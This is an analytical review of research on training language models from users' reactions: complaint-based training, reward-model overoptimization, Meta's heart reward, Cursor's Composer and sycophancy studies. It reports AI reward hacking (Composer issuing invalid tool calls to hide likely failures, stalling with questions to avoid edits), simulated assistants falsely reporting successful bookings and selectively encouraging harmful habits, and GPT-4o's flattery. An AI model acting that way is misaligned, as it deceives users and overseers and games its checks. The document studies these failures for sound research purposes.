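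They also trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 such replies at a time. As a comparison, they used KTO, a training method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely, whatever the user had praised or criticised. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 of the longer, harder requests in WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

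| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, praised or criticised (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

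Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, since training on its replies to random requests produced most of Mistral's gain. Training on replies that used the complaints gave the best MT-Bench scores but much worse WildBench scores than training on the other new replies. Results with LMSYS data were similar, except that using the complaints did not improve Mistral's MT-Bench score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

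In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers found that users often praised a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model and used praise to encourage it. Requests that led to praise also had the lowest quality in LMSYS, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat they had the highest quality, at 0.33. The collections may differ because LMSYS attracts people who come to test models. Labeling satisfaction more accurately would not solve the jailbreaking problem, because those users may well have been satisfied.

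Complaints about refusals cause the same problem in reverse, and a few of them can do a lot of damage. Peng and colleagues checked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected only 572 of about 186,000 labels. When they retrained their smaller reward model without these corrections, it scored a refusal above a harmful answer in 28.5% of cases involving sensitive requests, down from 90.4%. On harmless requests, it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal 97% of the time, up from 72%. Errors in 0.3% of the labels were enough to make the model favor answering over refusing, because nearly all of them concerned the same kind of reply.

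### Evidence that training on feedback helps

With those corrections, Peng and colleagues' reward models did well against conventional ones trained on preference pairs. The larger of the two, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. But it led on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more attractive style, with 69.7% compared with 62.8%. At a fixed dataset size, reward models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently better, as one would expect if some errors come from individual users' habits.

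The researchers then used the reward model to train a policy, Llama-3.1-8B. The policy generated eight replies to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a preference pair. The policy's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the same procedure used ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. When the researchers generated all the replies before training the policy, the average rose only to 58.6.

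Other positive results are smaller when measured against a suitable baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on about 8,400 praised replies, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 78% of the time. GPT-4 also preferred a model trained on the same number of random chats to the original 75% of the time. The original had never been trained to chat, so almost any chat data would have helped.

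Shi and colleagues made a stronger comparison, between training with and without user feedback. GPT-4 summarised what each complaining user seemed to want, and a model wrote a new reply to fit. Training on the resulting pairs raised Phi 3's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 15.4% to 32.4%. Training on GPT-4's replies to ordinary prompts, with no user feedback, raised it to 30.5%. Across three models and two ways of writing the replies, the advantage of user feedback ranged from 0.3 to 6.9 points.

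*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the fact that complaints are common and praise is rare. In each training pair, the rejected reply is one that a user complained about. The model being trained writes the chosen reply after seeing the complaint, and writes a new one in each round as it improves. Two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples raised the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.7 to 51.1, and using all 11,000 examples raised it to 51.7. When the model wrote both replies and only the chosen one took account of the complaint, the score barely changed from the original 48.7, reaching 48.9. When the chosen replies were praised replies from the logs, the score fell to 37.9.

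Wang and colleagues conclude that real failures are especially informative. Another possible explanation is that the logged replies came from ChatGPT models that were already old when the study appeared. Training a newer model to avoid those replies could improve it even if users had liked them, and training it to favour them could make it worse. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen logged replies as the rejected ones would show how much the complaints contributed.

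Users also react without writing anything. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded crowd workers' mouse movements and, through webcams, their gaze as they read chatbot replies. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw two replies side by side and stated which they preferred, so the researchers could check their predictions against self-reports. Reward models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time. A model that also used the recordings reached 64%, mainly from how long people spent on each reply and how far they read. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the test data to help choose the 50 most useful features. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. The method can only score replies that somebody has already read.

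### Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test of repaired replies

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback looked useless in earlier work because the judges could not detect what it had fixed. They tested this on artificial errors and real complaints.

For the artificial errors, a language model damaged good replies to 500 difficult requests. It altered each reply in four ways: by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. The same model wrote a short complaint about each error. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve each damaged reply, with and without the complaint.

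For the real complaints, they extracted 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from chat logs and kept only the 48% that a language model judged would apply to anyone making the same request. In their example of feedback that fails this test, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model trained on the original request paired with the vegan recipe would learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues had no such filter, which may help to explain their poor WildBench results.

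A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each complaint and judged whether the new reply had resolved it:

| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Artificial errors, small model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two new replies directly, this time without seeing the complaint. On the real conversations, it preferred the reply written without the complaint by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one. The rest were ties.

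That isn't necessarily a mistake if both replies solved the problem, so the researchers looked at the cases in which only the reply written with the complaint had solved it. There were 215 such cases for the large model and 274 for the small one, and the judge preferred the reply written with the complaint in only 34% and 54% of them, respectively. It did better on the artificial errors, at 55% and 81%.

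Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that models have trouble judging errors they cannot fix. When they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's replies, it picked the repaired one 88% of the time if it had fixed the same error unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed the complaint. They also think that judges favor style, because replies written without the complaint contained more changes of tone and formatting and fewer of substance. One of their checks fits this explanation: the judge chose the original replies over the damaged ones, which differed in little but the error, at least 96% of the time.

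The result for real conversations is much less certain because it depends on another inferred label, Gemini's verdict on whether a complaint was resolved. When a person judged the same question, the kappa between their verdicts and Gemini's was 0.81 for the artificial errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints, on 63 examples. A kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on 76% of the complaints if each considered 80% resolved, when chance agreement would be 68%. If each considered half resolved, they would agree on 62%.

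Random errors of this size would not create a false advantage for feedback and would tend to hide a real one, but a shared error could create a false advantage. Gemini saw the complaint when it judged whether the problem was solved, and it may mistake a reply that repeats the complaint's wording for a solution.

Gemini's unreliable verdicts also weaken the finding about the judge. For the large model, the judge preferred replies written with the complaint in 34% of the deciding cases and 33% of all real cases, so its preference barely depended on whether Gemini had declared the problem solved. The judge may have missed real repairs, or many of the repairs may not have been real. The artificial errors are better evidence that judges overlook repairs, because a person mostly confirmed the verdicts in those cases.

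### Why the content of a complaint matters more than its polarity

The same study measured how much a model gains from knowing only that a reply was bad. The artificial complaints came in three strengths. For a reversed condition, the strongest might be "It should be True, not False", the middle one "Check your if statement", and the weakest "Nope". The researchers tested the two weaker kinds on a fifth of the cases.

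| What the model was told | Large model solved | Small model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That the reply was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Knowing only that the reply was wrong produced about a third of the gain from a full correction, and a "dissatisfied" label conveys no more than that. However, these complaints were always justified, and the model that wrote them had access to the answer. Real complaints are vaguer, and only 18 of the 101 in the 2024 manual count included a correction.

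Polarity is also easy to guess when negative messages outnumber positive ones 15 to 1, so learning it provides only about a third of a bit of information on average. And a low score applies to the whole reply. If a user complains about one line of code, a reward model trained on the label will also penalize the good explanation around it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid polarity labels and reward models altogether. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up message and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier reply. The training signal for word i is

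$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation so far, o the follow-up message and y_{<i} the part of the reply before that word. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model had given "water" a probability of 0.6, and gives it 0.1 after reading the objection. The signal is then log(0.1/0.6), or −1.8, so training makes the extra words less likely without penalising the "YES".

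After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved by only 1 to 3 points on each of the five measures the researchers used. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on one benchmark of general requests but lost about 1 point on difficult requests.

Tone can also matter less when a message describes the problem. A model that takes "Great" literally in "Great, it broke again" can still learn from the rest of the sentence that the script failed. Apart from its tone, "Thanks anyway" contains almost no information about what went wrong.

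### Judging inferred labels by other inferred labels

In these studies a language model often decides both what the user wanted and whether the new reply provides it. Its judgment then depends heavily on the information it is given. When Liu and colleagues showed their reward model the user's complaint, the win rate of replies based on that complaint more than doubled. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to choose the reply that fitted a user's stated preference until they gave it that preference as a checklist.

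Neither arrangement measures the user's satisfaction. A judge that doesn't see the complaint must score replies by its own standards, and will undervalue anything the user wanted that it would not have predicted. If the judge does see the complaint, it checks whether the reply complies with it, so a harmful reply could pass when the user was angry about a justified refusal.

Chang and colleagues' results show how far a judge's scores can be from what users say they want. They trained eight small language models on preferences from different sources, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted partly from mouse movements raised the average score by 0.35. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the users' own stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, though the method differed slightly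 because those choices had no confidence score. Even so, if GPT-4.1-mini's scores had measured what these users wanted, the stated choices would probably have raised them at least as much as the predicted ones.

Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid the problem. Peng and colleagues' policy improved from 83.6% to 87.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 78.7% to 82.1% on IFEval, where a program checks whether the reply followed instructions. Training with ArmoRM, a reward model that had not learned from these conversations, produced gains of 3.1 and 1.9 points, so user feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. All four models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained also improved on IFEval, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. These results are fairly good evidence that follow-up messages contain usable information about whether a reply was correct. They are weak evidence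 that reward models recognize frustration or sarcasm, because a policy can get better at arithmetic even if its reward model misreads sarcastic messages.

For those, someone would have to show the new reply to the person who complained and ask whether it was better. Researchers who work from old logs can't do that, but a company with a running chatbot could do it for a random sample of complaints, also showing each person a reply written without the complaint for comparison.

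## What happens when a model is trained to please an imperfect reward

A reward model can accurately predict how users react to the replies an assistant already gives and still be a poor training target. Training pushes the assistant toward the replies that score highest, and some replies score highest only because the reward model overrates them.

### Choosing the best of several replies

The simplest way to optimize against a reward is best-of-n selection. The assistant writes n replies to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the reward R and the true value V of such replies are jointly normal, with a correlation of r. Measured in standard deviations from the average,

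$$V = rR + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where E is noise unrelated to R. Choosing a reply for its high R leaves the average of E at zero, so the expected gain in true value is r times the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution:

| Replies to choose from | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 3.24 |
| Gain in true value when r = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.62 |

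With 16 replies and an r of 0.5, the developer gains 0.88 standard deviations of true value, compared with 1.77 with a perfect reward. With a perfect reward, the developer could gain 0.88 by choosing from only three or four replies. At every n, the improvement measured by the imperfect reward is twice the true improvement. True value still keeps rising with n in this model, so further optimization at worst wastes computing power.

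The r in the formula describes replies to the same prompt, and ordinary accuracy tests may not measure it. A reward model that has learned that people who want birthday poems are happier than people with billing problems will predict satisfaction fairly well across conversations, but this does not help it choose between two answers to a billing question.

Random label errors mostly slow the gains down. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a similar model the gain in true value cannot exceed

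$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true value, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Choosing the best of 16 replies has a K of 1.84, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, only a little above the 1.77 in the table.

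The researchers then used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to define true value. It labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models. The smaller models then chose the best of up to 8,192 replies. The largest gain in true value grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, even when a third of the labels were wrong, although the fit was then slightly looser. More labels therefore allow more optimization, but the benefit grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The label errors were independent, so the result does not extend to errors that observers share.

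### When true value falls

In other experiments, too much optimization made the policy worse, an effect researchers call overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also used a "gold" reward model in place of people. As the policy moved away from the starting model, its gold score rose and then fell, while the score it was optimizing kept rising. This happened with both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The jointly normal model cannot produce this decline, so some other kind of error must be involved.

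One candidate is heavy-tailed error, where enormous mistakes are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's replies is wrongly scored at 10,000 by the reward model. A policy that writes such a reply once in a thousand replies raises its average reward by about 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006, so the drift penalty hardly discourages it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed errors some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit.

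Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for high-scoring text and found nothing a policy could easily exploit. They point out that a bounded reward cannot have heavy tails. A predicted probability of satisfaction can never exceed 1, so heavy tails are probably not the main danger here. The more serious problem is that errors may depend on true value, as the researchers suspect.

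Dependent errors matter because the policy can learn to cause them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that both best-of-n selection and training with a drift penalty make a trait more common if it is overrepresented among high-reward replies. Suppose 20% of the starting model's replies agree with a user's mistake, and the reward model scores them one point higher than replies that correct it. With a drift penalty β of 0.5, the best policy agrees 65% of the time:

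$$\frac{0.2\,e^{1/0.5}}{0.2\,e^{1/0.5}+0.8} = 0.65$$

With a β of 0.25, it agrees 93% of the time.

The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. On 30–40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected them. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate could miss both changes.

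### Changing what users express

A policy can change how a user behaves after reading a reply, unlike the right answer to an arithmetic problem, which is fixed. When satisfaction is inferred from that behavior, the policy can therefore earn a reward without helping users any more.

Suppose 60 out of 100 users are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied users say thanks and 20% of the other 40 complain, the developer sees 6 thanks and 8 complaints. The policy then learns to end every reply with a warm farewell. Out of politeness, 15% of the satisfied users now say thanks and only 10% of the dissatisfied ones complain, so the developer sees 9 thanks and 4 complaints. The positive share of reactions has risen from 43% to 69%, but there are still only 60 satisfied users. This happens even though every label is correct and annotators could agree on all of them.

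Users can also be truly satisfied with replies that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies about conflicts with other people raised users' ratings of response quality by 0.38 on the study's scale and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.51. The same replies made users more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

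Ratings from real users show a similar split. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users seem to reward harmful conversations unless they have noticed the harm. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show how the same users would have rated different replies.

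A reward model need not follow this pattern. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit such behaviour, the rate of problematic replies hardly changed. That model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, whereas a model trained only on thumbs ratings might well have raised the rate.

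### Meta's "Love" reward

The most detailed public account of training on users' reactions is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the hearts that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Users attach one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

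P[Love] is a reward model trained on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. On new conversations, it ranked a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably came from recognising the context, since hearts are concentrated in companionship and personal writing and often come at the end of a conversation.

The predictions were far better for whole models. The researchers ran ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's P[Love] scores. Those averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when each version went live.

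Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), and P[Love] had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
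| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The aggressive version clearly received more hearts, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Its tone was more cheerful, but it also began ending conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and in one case it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

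The model learned to say goodbye more often because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get a heart. But farewells explain only a small part of the gain. If the extra 2.1% of messages with "bye" got hearts at double the average rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the rest presumably came from the change in tone. Users may have enjoyed the cheerfulness, but P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the extra hearts are no evidence that the answers got better.

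Shorter conversations may also have raised the share of messages that received a heart. Meta counted hearts per message, and users tend to give them at the end of a conversation. If one conversation in 100 earns a heart and conversations last ten messages, the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot says goodbye after eight messages instead, the rate rises by a quarter, even though users are no happier. Han and colleagues do not report conversation lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

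### Predicting averages and predicting individuals

Whether a user taps a heart depends heavily on their habits and mood, which the reward model has no access to. These differences average out over many users. At a rate of 0.1%, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts, and that total typically varies by only about 3% by chance. The developer can then measure differences between versions that would not show up in a single conversation.

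Errors that affect every version of a model equally also cancel when a developer compares versions, as they do when ranking replies, but that advantage disappears once the developer trains on the reward. In an invented example, ten versions differ in how well they serve users and how often they say goodbye. Differences in service move the reaction rate by a standard deviation of 1, and differences in farewells move it by 0.3. If the two are unrelated, the reaction rate correlates at 0.96 with how well each version serves its users. Training on reactions then produces an eleventh version whose farewells raise the rate by 2 points while its worse service lowers it by 0.5. The reaction rate rises by 1.5 even though users are worse off. The correlation of 0.96 was accurate for the first ten versions but could not have predicted this result.

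Nobody had optimized Meta's ten versions directly for hearts, so they resembled the ten in the example. Ten versions are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99.

P[Love] kept predicting hearts after training. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and the actual increases in hearts, 9.7% and 28%, match those figures within the margin of error. Training weakened the connection between getting a heart and giving a helpful answer, and a correlation with hearts does not measure that connection.

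Predictions of live results can also fail outright. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes an online recommender system whose scores on some reward measures improved after training, while live engagement showed no significant change. Even a live test can mislead. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that a model can improve its results by getting users to send the kinds of prompts it handles well, and that users' behaviour may shift as a new model loses its novelty. For example, users might give a cheerful tone fewer hearts in the tenth week than in the first.

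### Cursor's two exploits

Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a repeated cycle of about five hours in which the company collects reactions to the current model, turns them into rewards, trains the model, checks the result against its test suites and releases a new version. In a live test of Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code.

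These gains are small, and the account gives no margins of error. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster, which could have reduced complaints by itself. But the two measures support each other, because a user who is merely being polite has no reason to keep bad code.

Composer also found two ways to avoid penalties. The first exploited how Cursor filtered its data and had nothing to do with users' moods. Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid tool call (a badly formed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures weren't counted. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

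The other exploit came from the part of the reward based on edits. Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Neither exploit arose from inferred dissatisfaction, so they are not evidence that Cursor misread its users. But a satisfaction reward can also fail to penalize avoidance. If silent users don't affect the reward, a policy can avoid complaints by steering people away from difficult tasks or by giving replies that leave them with nothing to say.

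Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes exploits easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't put up with them. This is a good argument for code, which soon fails if it is wrong, but the thumbs-up ratings from users with newly acquired false beliefs suggest that it is weaker for advice and emotional support.

### Flattery and manipulation

Researchers had warned about such effects before these systems were public. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users sought support for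 harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. A reward with a low average error rate can therefore still train a policy to give bad replies if the policy can tell which users will reward them.

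The simulated users behaved as the researchers instructed, so the study does not show how common such users are. The model was also small by current standards. But a more capable model would probably be better at finding these users. In a service with millions of users, even 2% is a large group.

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

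OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI trusted these results over the concerns of some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

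This case shows that a live test can repeat the reward's mistake, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped train the model were also among the measures OpenAI used to decide whether people liked it. These were users' own ratings, so more accurate labels of their satisfaction would not have helped. The case does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

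In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present once the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases, from 82% to 94% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These results complicate the common belief that preference training makes models sycophantic.

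These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which training can increase or reduce a trait depending on what the reward favours. The three model families were trained on ordinary preference data, with no reward for live users' approval. The study is therefore good evidence against blaming preference training in general, but weaker evidence about systems like Meta's or the withdrawn version of GPT-4o.

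### Which errors each remedy addresses

A limit on drift protects against replies that the starting model would almost never write, which the reward model has had little chance to learn about. It does much less to prevent increases in habits that are already common. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 0.017 to the KL divergence if nothing else changes, roughly a hundredth of what choosing the best of 16 replies adds. Meta used a drift penalty, and the farewells still increased. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is sensible when the errors come from having too little data but will not help if users reliably send hearts in reply to goodbyes.

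Adding other rewards helps with harms that those rewards can detect. Meta's helpfulness and safety rewards probably prevented larger losses, but each reward scored a separate set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not directly check the replies scored for hearts during training. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for hearts only among replies that already score well on helpfulness. They expect this to allow goodbyes at the natural end of a conversation and block needless ones.

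If the developer knows which trait the reward overrates, they can penalise it directly. In the earlier example, subtracting one point from every reply that agrees with a mistake would keep such replies at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. However, the developer needs a reliable detector, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The policy stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. Adding standard safety data, even as three quarters of the total, improved the policy's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

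New data correct a reward model when the policy has changed since the reward model was trained. If users tire of constant farewells, they will stop sending hearts, and a reward model trained on the new conversations can learn this. Cursor's five-hour cycle is an extreme version of this approach. But the policy in Williams and colleagues' simulations still learned to manipulate users despite training on new feedback every round, because the simulated users kept rewarding the manipulation.

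Delaying feedback helps when people cannot immediately tell whether a reply was good. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw simulated consequences of an assistant's advice before they rated it. Across three consulting tasks, models trained on these ratings were more useful than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. OpenAI also said after the rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring that by whether users return has two problems. Han and colleagues found such long-term signals much harder to predict, and sycophantic replies made people say they were more likely to return.

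None of these methods measures whether inferred satisfaction still tracks actual satisfaction after training. To find out, a developer has to survey a random sample of users of both the old and the new model, and keep the answers out of the reward. Detecting a fall in satisfaction from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 users in each group. Since flattery can affect survey answers too, the developer should also check results that it can't change, such as whether the user's script now runs.
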